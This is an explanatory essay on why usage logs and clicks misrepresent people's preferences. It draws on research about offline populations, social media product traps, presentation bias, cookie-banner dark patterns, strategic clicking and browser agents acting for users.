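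Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by two percentage points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away. The poll results would be the same in both cases. Knowing people's ages and home towns helps, because it shows how support changed within each group, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this is enough in general. Panel data, which follows the same people over time, can distinguish between the two explanations. Facebook and Google have long records of individual users, but these mostly cover what people do online.

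A long record can also mislead if it leaves out something that the person's choices depend on. For example, Ana's college emails her a code each time she logs in, so before every study session she opens her inbox to get the code and then goes to the college website. If the model has no variable for whether she has the code, it can't represent why she opens the inbox first, and it may assign value to the inbox itself. It would then predict that she would keep opening her inbox before studying even after the college abolished the codes.

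The fact needed to interpret what someone does online is often offline. If a bus strike keeps Ana from her Thursday choir for a month, she may watch videos on those four Thursdays instead. Someone who saw her viewing log but didn't know about the strike could wrongly conclude that her taste for videos was growing.

### People who are seldom or never on a screen

Some people leave almost no digital record of what they do. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026).

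Some groups of people are more likely to be offline than others. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The share is 82% in towns and cities and 63% in the countryside, 79% among men and 74% among women, and 86% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among everyone else. According to a summary of the same figures by the Egyptian cabinet's information centre, published by Elbalad News, only 17% of rural people in low-income countries are online. A farmer in one of these places is therefore likely to be missing from logs of clicks and scrolling.

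The 6.3 billion people counted as online include some who hardly use the internet. ITU's *Indicator 17.8.1* counts anyone who has used it from any location in the last three months, even if they only borrowed a phone once to look up a bus time. The average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 GB of data a month in high-income countries and 3.4 GB in low-income ones. These averages are per subscription, not per person, but they suggest that logs from poorer countries contain less data.

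Light users' logs are also harder to interpret. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1% of average income, compared with 1.2% worldwide. Someone who pays that much may avoid videos she would love to watch because they use up her data. An analyst who applied a choice model fitted to people with unlimited data would wrongly infer that she dislikes videos. If the analyst also counts every click equally, a person online for 30 hours a month could count 60 times as much as one online for half an hour. Giving each person equal weight would remove that imbalance, but the analyst would still need a choice model that included the price of data to interpret the light user's few clicks.

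Other people have someone else use the device for them. According to ISPreview, a British broadband news site, the UK communications regulator Ofcom's survey-based *Adults' media use and attitudes report 2026* found that 42% of adults without internet access at home had asked someone to do something online for them. Of those, 56% had asked for help with shopping and 37% with health services.

When one person shops for another, the logs misrepresent both of them. If Ana orders her grandmother's groceries, Ana's log fills up with tinned peaches and large-print crosswords, and her grandmother still has no log. The order may also differ from what her grandmother would have picked, because Ana decides which brands to mention over the phone and what to buy when something is out of stock. Separating the two sets of preferences requires knowing who each order was for, and a shop's log may not show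 that unless it can be inferred from the delivery address.

### Why reweighting cannot recover the missing preferences

Analysts often correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting it. Suppose half the adults in a town are over 60, but only 100 of the 1,000 people in a click log are. The analyst counts each older user as five people and each younger user as a little over half a person, so that each group makes up half the total. This works if the older people in the log want much the same things as the older people missing from it.

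That assumption is doubtful when people are missing for reasons related to what they want. ISPreview reports that 68% of British adults without home internet said they were not interested or saw no need for it, while 38% mentioned complexity and 25% cost. If a council used its website's log to decide whether to close its telephone line, it would be learning from people who are happy to use a website. Counting each older website user five times would not add anyone who depends on the telephone. Reweighting also cannot represent a group with no one in the log, because there are no records to weight.

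A short calculation shows how much remains unknown. Let s be the share of people who are online, p₁ the share of them who have some preference, and p₂ the share of offline people who have it. The share in the whole population is

p = s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₂

At best, we can learn from a log what share of internet users hold a preference. The share among people who are offline could be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose an observer knew for certain that 60% of internet users preferred one policy to another. With 76% of the world online, worldwide support could be anywhere from 46% to 70%. Among rural people in low-income countries, where 17% are online, support could be anywhere from 10% to 93% if the same 60% held for those online. More clicks would not narrow either range, because they come from the people whose preferences the observer already knows.

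In practice we often know more than this, because people have a lot in common. We can tell without a farmer's browsing history that she would rather not be in pain or lose a child. For preferences like these, information about other people is a good starting point, and the extreme values of p₂ are absurd. Such information is a much worse guide to preferences that depend on how someone lives, such as whether a clinic should replace its waiting room with an app, or whether grazing land matters more than a new road. Anyone who uses other people's preferences to estimate the missing ones should state the assumption that they are similar, since the log can't be used to test it.

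### A check to make before opening the log

The person holding the log should first list the outcomes that its owner cares about. The list has to come from a source other than the log, such as the owner, someone who knows her well or a general list of what people do with their time, because a list drawn from the log would leave out the things this check is meant to find. For each outcome, the person should then write down what entry it could have left, who else might have left the same entry, and whether the log covers enough time to include the result. A list for Ana might look like this.

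| What Ana cares about | What the log could contain | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Singing in the choir | Nothing, since she arranges it all in person | No trace |
| Keeping fit | A fitness app, which many people open without exercising | Weak proxy |
| Swimming | A paid booking for a lane | Good proxy if present, weak evidence if absent |
| Becoming a nurse | Course notes, but neither the exam nor the job | Steps only, goal outside the record |
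| Her grandmother's comfort | Groceries and train tickets | Weak proxy, mixed with her grandmother's own tastes |

When a log comes from many people, the check also needs a second list of the people the decision will affect, showing who never goes online, who rarely does, and who has someone else do it for them.

An outcome marked "no trace" should go into the model as unknown rather than as zero, which many programs would enter by default.

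## Preferences about shared conditions and other people

A fuller record would fill some gaps in Ana's log. For example, a camera in the church hall would show her singing. But someone could follow Ana around all day and still not learn how much she cares about the river in her town. The state of the river is a shared condition, which no one can choose with a single click. Other shared conditions include clean air, the tone of public debate, and whether everyone her age uses the same app.

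### Why caring about a river need not change any click

Suppose that Ana's overall satisfaction is

U = v(x) + g(q)

Here x is what she does online, q is the state of the river, and v and g are the values she puts on each. When she chooses between a video and an article, she compares

[v(video) + g(q)] − [v(article) + g(q)] = v(video) − v(article)

The river cancels out. In the table, Ana values a clean river at 100 points and her flatmate doesn't care about it at all.

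| Person and state of the river | Video | Article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, clean river | 103 | 102 | 1 |
| Ana, dirty river | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Her flatmate, clean or dirty river | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Ana and her flatmate can therefore leave identical logs. Inconsistent choices don't help tell the two apart either, because the chance of a click in the logistic formula depends only on the difference, which is 1 in every row.

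Many preferences about other people have the same form. Ana may care a great deal whether families in a distant war are safe, even if nothing she does online that evening affects their safety.

Economists have long recognised that people can value things they never use. According to Resources' *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), most economists remember a 1967 paper by John Krutilla for its list of reasons why people value the environment. One reason is that they use it, and another is that they may enjoy the mere existence of a unique landscape.

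This kind of value became a legal problem in the United States when the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the government to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, advised the agency responsible, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Some losses are fairly easy to price, such as a fishing crew's missing catch or a motel's drop in takings compared with a normal season. But people who never visit a beach can also lose something when oil covers it, and for their loss the panel saw "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails". The panel was considering all behavior, including travel and shopping, so the difficulty isn't limited to what people do on screens. Economists therefore turned to surveys that ask people what they would pay to prevent the damage.

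The river cancels out only if its state doesn't affect what Ana's activities are worth to her, and her activities don't affect its state. If she swims in the river, she may book the pool less often once the water is clean, and an observer could learn something from that change. But the bookings would show only what the river is worth to her as a place to swim, not what she would still feel about it if she gave up swimming.

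Caring about the river may also change what Ana likes to read. If she follows news about it, those articles have a higher v for her than for her flatmate. But reading them is only weak evidence of caring about the river, since a chemistry student might read the same articles for an essay, and Ana might avoid them because they upset her.

### What petitions and donations reveal

Ana can affect the river very slightly by signing a petition or giving money. Suppose her town has 100,000 residents, a clean river is worth $200 to each of them, and the clean-up costs $1 million. The clean-up would be worth $20 million to the residents together, 20 times its cost.

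Helping to get the river cleaned up isn't worthwhile for any one of them. If Ana's signature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the council's decision, signing gains her an average of 0.2 cents. If she values the few minutes it takes at 50 cents, she won't bother. Someone who valued the river at $20,000 would gain only 20 cents and wouldn't bother either. A donation of $20 would pay for one fifty-thousandth of the clean-up, which is worth less than half a cent to Ana. She would enjoy a clean river even if she gave nothing, so she does better by letting others pay for it, which economists call free-riding.

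Plenty of people sign and donate anyway. They may feel a duty to, a friend may have asked them, or they may enjoy giving, which economists call a "warm glow". Arrow and colleagues report the observation that most people give nothing to most charities but at least $10 or $20 to the ones they support. A donation is therefore good evidence that someone approves of a cause, but its size doesn't reliably show how much they care about the result, because the amount also depends on their income, how much they enjoy giving and how much they expect others to give.

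Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffield and Patterson on the flow of water in two Montana rivers where two rare species of fish spawn. The researchers asked one group of people whether they would contribute to a conservation organisation that would maintain the flow, and gave a similar group the chance to contribute real money. More people offered to contribute when the question was hypothetical, but among those who offered, the amounts were much the same. Arrow and colleagues took this and similar studies as signs that surveys overstate what people will really pay. That is a fair conclusion about payments, but it doesn't establish what the fish are worth to anyone, since a person who cares about them may still keep her money and hope that others give.

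If Ana's log shows that she signed the petition, she probably wants the river cleaned. If she didn't sign, she may not care, or she may have thought one more name would make no difference.

### When the best choice depends on what everyone else does

With the river, Ana's choice hardly matters because so many other people are involved. On a social media platform, other people's choices can also determine which choice is best for her. Suppose that everyone she knows uses the same platform, and compare two groups with these scores:

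| Situation | People who would welcome its closure | People who would hate its closure |
|---|---|---|
| On the platform while others are on it | 2 | 2 |
| Off it while others are on it | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone off it | 3 | −5 |

People in both groups stay because they would lose 2 points by leaving alone, so their logs look the same. Their scores differ only in a situation that never occurs during logging, so recording for more weeks would not distinguish the groups.

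The log also does not show whether an agreement to leave would last. If being the only person on the platform is worth 1 to those who would welcome its closure, nobody would want to go back once everyone had left. If it is worth 4, each of them would be tempted to return, and someone would have to enforce the agreement.

Economists usually measure what a product is worth to a person by the payment she would need to give it up while everyone else keeps it. Suppose she values using the product at 2, going without it while others use it at 0, and nobody having it at 3. The usual measure is then 2 − 0, or 2. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) compares this with how much better off she is than if nobody had the product, which is 2 − 3, or −1. The paper defines a product market trap as a case where a person chooses to use a product but would be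 better off if nobody did. Standard analyses rule out such traps by assuming that the number of users doesn't affect people who don't use the product. Anyone who treats time on a platform as a measure of how glad people are that it exists makes the same assumption.

In an experiment to find out whether these traps exist, the researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. The researchers would later draw a random amount and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

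The researchers then described a larger deactivation involving all participating students at the same university. According to Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 working paper, they promised to carry it out if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students. Users said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts if the researchers were also asking the other participants to do so. They also said whether they would pay, or need to be paid, to have everyone's accounts deactivated together. The table gives current users' average answers, taken from a later summary of the research, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

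| Four-week deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user deactivates | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The user deactivates and the researchers ask other participants to do the same | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants deactivate, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The fall from $55 to $39 means that TikTok is less useful with fewer people on it, but that alone would not make anyone pay to shut it down. People would pay only if others' use made life off the platform worse. By the same subtraction as in the example, the average user considered being off TikTok alone about $79 worse than everyone being off it together.

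These are averages, and users disagreed a good deal. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence, while many others were glad to have it. Users who wanted a platform gone most often said they still used it for fear of missing out, which 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users gave as their main reason. People who didn't use the platforms were even more in favor of a shutdown, and 83% of those without TikTok would have paid something for one.

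Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the procedure with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users put a large positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them. The negative values for TikTok and Instagram are therefore unlikely to come from the wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology companies.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. All the participants were students, and only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Of those who refused for Instagram, 42% said they didn't want to be without their account while their friends still had theirs. Respondents thought the large Instagram shutdown had about a 45% chance of happening, which may have made some answers less careful. However, those who considered it more likely valued the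 platform even more negatively.

The results also depend on the question asked. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, far fewer than the 60% who put a negative value on it in the experiment. People may want a month's break on campus without wanting the app to disappear for good. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together, so they have a stake in the idea.

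Even the smaller percentages are a problem for anyone inferring preferences from usage logs. Ana's daily use is evidence that she would rather be on the platform than be the only one off it, but it is little evidence that she is glad the platform exists.

### Preferences about what other people see

People also have preferences about what other people see. Ana might enjoy an angry post about a politician but not want the platform to show it to a million people. If x is her own feed and q is what everyone else sees, this case has the same structure as the river example. Her clicks reflect v, but nothing in her feed lets her choose q.

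Lazar and colleagues argue that values about society "rarely manifest as discrete choices" that a recommender system could observe. Their example is someone who wants online debate to support democracy but has no way to show this by clicking. They add that systems built to maximise short-run engagement tend to reproduce failures of collective action that most users would have rejected in advance.

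Surveys suggest that many people have such preferences. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* reports a survey of 511 people, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents thought divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but were unlikely to. Most participants shared these views, which were only weakly related to their politics or how much they used social media.

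Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. Ranking by engagement can then spread such posts further. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter and found that its engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to other groups, compared with a feed that put the newest posts first.

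People's survey answers can differ from what they share without either being insincere, because the two concern different outcomes. Respondents said what should spread through a whole society, while a share mostly reflects what one person felt like passing on to her followers. The difference may also arise because a small number of very active users do most of the sharing, or because respondents gave the answers that sounded respectable when answering required no sacrifice.

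The survey may also overstate how much people agree, since nearly everyone can favour accurate posts while disagreeing about which posts are accurate. It is good evidence that people care about what others see, but it wouldn't give a platform a ranking of actual posts.

### Votes, reports and other acts on a screen

People also express preferences about shared conditions online when they vote in ballots, donate, and report posts that they think nobody should see. These acts provide some evidence of those preferences, but how much depends on the act.

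A vote is considerably better evidence than a petition. Let π be the chance that Ana's action decides the outcome, g the value of a clean river to her, and c the effort of acting. Signing a petition gains her πg − c, which is negative for almost everyone when π is tiny. Now suppose the council holds a vote on charging every resident a $10 levy, which would raise the full $1 million. Voting yes rather than no gains her π(g − 10), since she pays the levy only if it passes and the effort of voting is the same either way. However small π is, this is positive if the river is worth $200 to her and negative if it is worth $4, so once she has decided to vote, she has no reason to vote against her own interests.

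Arrow and colleagues recommended that surveys imitate a referendum partly for this reason. They also warned that people who think their vote will have no effect may answer without much thought, or not at all. From one vote on a $10 levy, an observer can learn only whether Ana thinks the river is worth more than $10 to her, not whether she values it at $11 or $20,000. Many ballots are also secret, so her log may not contain her vote.

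Reports to moderators affect what other people see, but people make them for different reasons. Appel, Pan and Roberts, in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, studied why Democrats and Republicans disagree about removing misinformation. They argue that besides disagreeing about what is false, people may want to keep false posts that help their own party, or may differ about whether platforms should remove misinformation at all. Suppose Ana reports a false story about the party she supports. She may object to all false stories, or only to ones that hurt her side. To tell which, an observer would need to know whether she sees false stories about the other party and whether she reports those too.

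A platform can design signals that are harder for people to use to favor their own side. Lazar and colleagues give the example of Community Notes on X, which adds annotations to posts and ranks them partly by whether reviewers with different political views approve of them. These reviews are useful evidence of which annotations people on both sides value, but they come only from people who choose to review. They also don't show what sort of public debate those people would like to have.

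Acts such as signing, donating and reporting are worth looking for in a log, and they deserve more weight than an ordinary click on the same subject. Most people's logs will contain few of them. Their absence is weak evidence that a person doesn't care, because these acts take effort and usually change very little.

### Could this person's click have changed the outcome?

For each shared condition that matters to the decision, whoever holds a user's log should ask whether anything the user did on screen could have changed that condition. If so, they should also record how likely the action was to make a difference, what the user gave up to take it, and what other people were doing at the time. If Ana's log also included a social media account and a vote on the levy, the answers for her might be as follows.

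| Outcome | Could her click have changed it? | What the log supports |
|---|---|---|
| Which video plays next | Yes | A preference between videos, given a choice model |
| Whether she is on the platform while her friends are | Yes | She would rather be on it than off it alone |
| Whether the platform exists | No | Almost nothing |
| The river, through a petition | Hardly | If she signed, that she probably wants it cleaned, but not how much |
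| The river, through a vote on a $10 levy | Hardly, but she had no reason to vote against her own view | Whether a clean river is worth more than $10 to her |
| What strangers see in their feeds | Only by sharing or reporting particular posts | Her view of those posts, mixed with her other motives |

Even a log of a whole population's clicks does not show how people would vote on whether a platform should exist. The platform would close if all its users left, so their clicks together keep it open. But each user chose only whether to be on it while the others were.

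## What the person saw, knew and was steered towards

Ana's click decides which video plays next, so it is evidence of what she prefers. But she can choose only from the videos she noticed, she may be wrong about what they contain, and someone else designed the page. An observer who ignores these facts can misjudge her preferences even with many clicks to learn from.

### Noticing an item and liking it

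The simplest model of how layout affects clicks has two parts:

chance of a click = chance that the person notices the item × chance that it appeals to her once she has noticed it

Suppose readers of a news app always notice the article in first place but notice the one in fifth place only 20% of the time. They click the first article 30% of the time and the fifth 9% of the time. The first gets more than three times as many clicks, but readers who notice the fifth click it 45% of the time.

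| Position | Clicks | Readers who notice it | Appeal once noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 100% | 0.30 / 1.00 = 30% |
| Fifth | 9% | 20% | 0.09 / 0.20 = 45% |

Readers who see both would more often want the fifth article, so the order reverses. This result depends heavily on the noticing rates, which must come from another source because the log contains only clicks. If readers noticed the fifth article 30% of the time, the two would be equally appealing. If they noticed it half the time, its appeal would be 18%.

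Ana can't click an article she never saw, however much she would have liked it. In the logistic formula, by contrast, a strong enough preference can outweigh the pull of the presentation.

Researchers can measure what people look at by tracking their eyes, as Thorsten Joachims and co-workers did with search results in 2005. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) cites their study as evidence that clicks are informative but biased by presentation, because a click's meaning depends on the item's rank and the items around it. A click is therefore better evidence that someone preferred an item to the others they saw than that they thought it was good. If Ana reads the first two search results and opens the third, she probably expected it to be more useful than those two, but she may have thought all three looked poor.

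The two-part model also assumes that position affects only whether people notice an item. If readers treat the first position as a sign that an article is important, moving an article there makes it more appealing as well as easier to see. Correcting only for noticing would then still overestimate how much they like it.

### What a missing click means

If Ana doesn't click an article, she may not have seen it, or she may have seen it and disliked the look of it. Or she may have already learned what she wanted to know, either from a headline such as "River vote moved to 12 May" or from an article higher up.

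In the example, 91 of every 100 readers don't click the article in fifth place. Of those 91, 80 never noticed it and 11 noticed it but passed it over. Counting every missing click as a rejection would therefore be wrong about 88% of the time for fifth place, and even the remaining 12% would include readers who were satisfied by the headline.

Park's audit of a mobile news app illustrates how incomplete a record of exposure can be. It covers the first six months of 2026 and compares the interests users stated, the articles the app's recommender listed for them, and the articles they opened. For 11,440 clicks, the app had a list of recommendations for the same user on the same day, but only 11.29% of those clicks were on articles in the list. Lists drawn at random from the articles recommended to anyone that day would have included the clicked article about 9.13% of the time, so the recommender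 did slightly better than chance.

Users found most of their articles outside the recommendation list, and headline sections alone accounted for about 65% of clicks. Treating the list as the options users chose from would therefore be wrong for nearly nine clicks in ten. Even for the remaining clicks, it is uncertain whether users chose from the list, because an article on it may never have appeared on the screen, and the data don't show whether the app produced the list before or after the click.

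The audit also found that the category a person clicked most was among their stated interests for 77% of users. This figure overstates how closely clicks matched individual interests, since it was still 62% when Park shuffled the stated interests among users, presumably because many people read the same popular categories.

The clicks also covered a narrower range of subjects than the recommendations. The largest category made up 69% of clicks but only 37% of recommended articles. This is partly because most users had far more recommendations than clicks, and a few clicks can't cover many subjects, even if the user has wide interests. When Park compared equal numbers of each, the difference in variety became much smaller, although clicks remained somewhat more concentrated. The figures come from one app and may not hold for others, but the same problems can arise wherever a log doesn't fully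 record what users were exposed to.

### Ana's 40 cookie banners

Layout also affects choices between options that people do notice, by making one of them easier to choose. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested eight common designs for the pop-ups that ask website visitors to consent to data collection, in a field experiment with 40 participants. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed controls on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice was a banner or a barrier that blocked the page made no difference.

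If 60% of visitors would accept with an opt-out button on the first page, about 82% would accept without it. So for at least 22 of every 100 visitors, someone inferring a privacy preference from the click would reach opposite conclusions under the two designs. The experiment was small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but later work supports the general finding. *Cookiescanner* (2023) describes an experiment by Berens and co-workers in which showing the option to decline as a link instead of a button had a strong effect.

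The effect of colour is less clear. According to the same summary, Utz and co-workers found that highlighting a button influenced people's choices, but Graßl and co-workers could not confirm an effect of colour, and neither could Berens and co-workers later. Graßl and co-workers suggest that people have grown used to the trick. If they are right, an observer can't measure a design's influence once and apply the same correction for years.

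Ana's log contains 40 clicks on "accept all". Let w be what it is worth to her to stop one website from tracking her, and c the extra effort of refusing. If she knows how to refuse, she will do so when

w > c

Suppose a website user can accept tracking with one click but needs five to refuse it, and she would pay a cent to avoid each extra click. If she accepts, we can infer only that she would pay no more than 4 cents to avoid tracking. If refusing also took one click, the log entry would still be "accept all", but it would suggest that she doesn't mind tracking or even prefers it.

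Refusing may also be worth little to her because 39 other websites would go on tracking her, even if she would pay $50 a year for no tracking at all. And she may not know what she is agreeing to.

If all 40 banners had the same design and she accepted them by habit, the fortieth acceptance adds almost no evidence to the first. A mixture of designs would be more useful. If she refused whenever refusing took one click and accepted whenever refusing took five, the observer could conclude that she would rather not be tracked but doesn't think refusing is worth four extra clicks.

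Therefore, if Ana knew she could refuse, her acceptances show only that refusing wasn't worth the trouble to her. Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8% of the designs they examined met the minimal requirements they based on European law, so her banners may not have made refusing as easy as accepting.

### Mistaken beliefs and confusing pages

Even on a well-designed page, people act on beliefs that may be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed may conclude that she wanted a walk. An assistant that made the same inference might suggest longer walks, even though she wanted a drink.

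If Ana opens a page selling concert tickets, sees that they have sold out and leaves after three seconds, her short visit looks like a lack of interest, even though she may have wanted the tickets more than anything else she looked at that day.

Observers can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if we think someone could have taken an action when she couldn't, we may infer that she strongly prefers not to take it. Suppose an app has a setting that turns off autoplay, but the version on Ana's old phone lacks it. An observer who doesn't know this would see that she never turns autoplay off and take that as a sign that she likes it.

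Observers can make the opposite mistake when they don't know something the person knows, such as the bus strike that kept Ana from her choir.

Forgetting is harder to model than a single false belief. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, an observer tries to infer someone's goals from what she types on her laptop. She keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them, so the observer might infer that she intends to keep resetting them. Models of people with limited information can represent someone who never learned a fact, but they can't easily represent someone who forgets some strings of characters and remembers others.

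People can also click more because a site is confusing. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes a study that compared clicks on links with people's ratings. The researchers found what they called "negative engagement", meaning clicks that people made because they had trouble finding what they wanted. If Ana opens six pages of her college's website to find an exam date, she makes six times as many clicks as she would on a site that put the date on its front page. A system that tried to increase clicks would favour the worse site.

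Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a website that chooses one video a day for each user. Whether a user finished the video depended equally on how well it matched her tastes and how well its tricks, such as cliff-hangers, worked on her. When a recommender used both factors to choose the video she was most likely to finish, she finished it about 77% of the time. Choosing the video she would like best lowered that to about 46%.

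Users scored about −2.4 with the first recommender and +3 with the second, on a scale where zero meant doing something else instead. These results depend on the assumption that tricks matter as much as tastes, which Gorman and Armstrong did not test on real people. But the results do show that a recommender can get more people to finish videos while leaving them worse off. The number of finished videos is therefore a poor measure of what people want from a page designed to maximise that number.

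### When uncertainty helps the observer

Laidlaw and Russell argue in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that a person's ignorance can make her preferences easier to infer, as well as harder. One example is deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test shows that the traveller is healthy, nobody would order a quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about how the decision-maker weighs public health against freedom. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities may decide differently, so their decisions can reveal those priorities.

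Suppose Ana receives emails that may be from her college or may be scams. Let c be the loss from opening a scam and 1 − c the loss from ignoring a real email. Laidlaw and Russell show that the best rule is to open an email whenever the chance that it is real is at least c.

If Ana ignores emails that have a 25% chance of being real and opens those with a 35% chance, her c is between 0.25 and 0.35. At c = 0.3, ignoring a real email is about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as opening a scam. If every email were obviously real or obviously fake, Ana would open all the real ones and none of the fakes whatever her c was, so we couldn't learn c from her choices, however many emails she received.

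Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, an observer needs at least

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common close decisions are. If the chance that an email is real is spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1. Estimating c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes 74 emails. If close decisions are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

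The method can still work if the person ignores some of the evidence, for example if Ana never checks the sender's address. But it needs more data if the observer doesn't know which evidence she ignores.

The result rests on two strong assumptions. The observer must know the chances that the person faced, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely true in practice, and the person must weigh those chances in the standard way, which people often don't. Suppose Ana's c is 0.3, and she opens an email that she thinks has a 50% chance of being real. If the true chance is 20%, an observer who assumes she knew that would wrongly conclude that her c is at most 0.2. This is the same mistake as assuming that the customer knew the café was closed.

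Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion about people who are still learning how something works. If two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her presses reveal nothing about which fruit she likes.

A newcomer doesn't know which fruit each button tends to give. If she presses A, gets an apple and tends to press A again, she probably likes apples. If she tends to switch to B, she probably wanted a banana. Her preference shows in how her choices change after she sees the result. But if A nearly always gave apples, someone who already knew that would reveal more than the newcomer, because she could press the button for the fruit she wanted.

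Giles and Chan also simulated a learner with several possible reward functions. These differed only by the kind of shaping that made it impossible to tell whether Ana enjoyed her nursing notes. A settled person's behaviour gave no information about which reward function was correct, but the learner's changing behaviour eventually identified it when she chose fairly consistently.

But the observer has to model the learning. In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan tested an observer who wrongly assumed that the learner already knew the environment. After 181 attempts at the task, the observer gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above the initial 4%. An observer who knew that the learner was still learning, but was somewhat wrong about how, usually did better.

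All this evidence comes from simulated learners that followed simple rules, and nobody has a rule like that for how Ana learns. But it suggests treating her first weeks with a new app separately. They may contain information that later weeks lack, and an observer who assumes she knows what she is doing is most likely to be wrong during those weeks.

### Clicks meant to train the feed

Many people know that a recommender learns from their clicks, and some choose what to click with that in mind. Suppose Ana would get 2 points of enjoyment from a cat video, but she expects that watching it would fill her next ten recommendations with cats. If she would enjoy each of those half a point less than what she would otherwise have seen, she would lose 5 points later by watching the video. She skips it, and the recommender could infer from her log that she dislikes cat videos.

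In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed the results for 657 of them. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population.

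Everyone then listened to music in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. In reality, the player chose songs at random from the same collection for everyone, so differences between the groups could not come from the songs.

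| What participants heard about the algorithm | Effect on songs liked or disliked, compared with no information |
|---|---|
| It pays more attention to likes and dislikes | 2.9 more |
| It pays more attention to listening time | 3.0 fewer |

Participants in the likes group rated 11.7 songs on average, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by those in the listening-time group. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They also spent less time per song, as if they were sacrificing enjoyment of the music to give the algorithm more information.

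Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Cen and colleagues point out that likes fell even though the instructions about listening time never mentioned them. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on other buttons that nobody had mentioned. The distinction matters less to someone reading a log, because either way the number of likes depended on what people believed about the algorithm as well as on the songs.

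The evidence about listening time is weaker. Telling people that the algorithm would track how long they listened didn't significantly change their average listening time. Their listening times seemed to vary more from song to song, but this could have been due to chance.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported adapting their behaviour to algorithms on the platforms they normally use. Some said they ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much of it. Others said they used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. Even a complete log from one of these accounts may cover only one of its owner's moods.

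A click meant to teach can be very informative if the observer recognises it as one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a person and a machine that both know the person is trying to communicate what she wants, and concludes that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour to teach. Most logs don't distinguish a like that means "I enjoyed this" from one that means "show me more by this singer". People who click strategically may also click differently when the platform changes its algorithm, even though their tastes haven't changed.

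### Clicks by other people and by software

All these inferences depend on the log belonging to one person. Suppose Ana and her flatmate share a streaming account that offers a drama and a documentary each evening. Ana uses it on 60 evenings and always picks the drama, while her flatmate uses it on 40 and always picks the documentary. An observer who thinks only one person uses the account would infer a mild preference for drama, with a difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in the logistic formula. Neither flatmate has a mild preference, and a compromise between the two genres might not please either of them.

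The time of day or the device may help to distinguish people who share an account, but it doesn't help to separate Ana's tastes from those of the grandmother she shops for.

A newer difficulty is that the clicks may come from software instead of a person. Browser agents are programs that use a language model to carry out instructions, such as "buy milk", on websites. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, gave four agents 14 tasks on copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing websites. Some instructions included a value or preference, such as frugality or a vegan diet, and others included only the task.

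Without such guidance, the agents tended to choose cheap or highly rated options. All the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40% of the products available. If Ana asked one of these agents for milk, her log would make her look thrifty even if she would have picked an expensive organic brand herself. A recommender that learned from the log would treat the agent's choices as her preferences.

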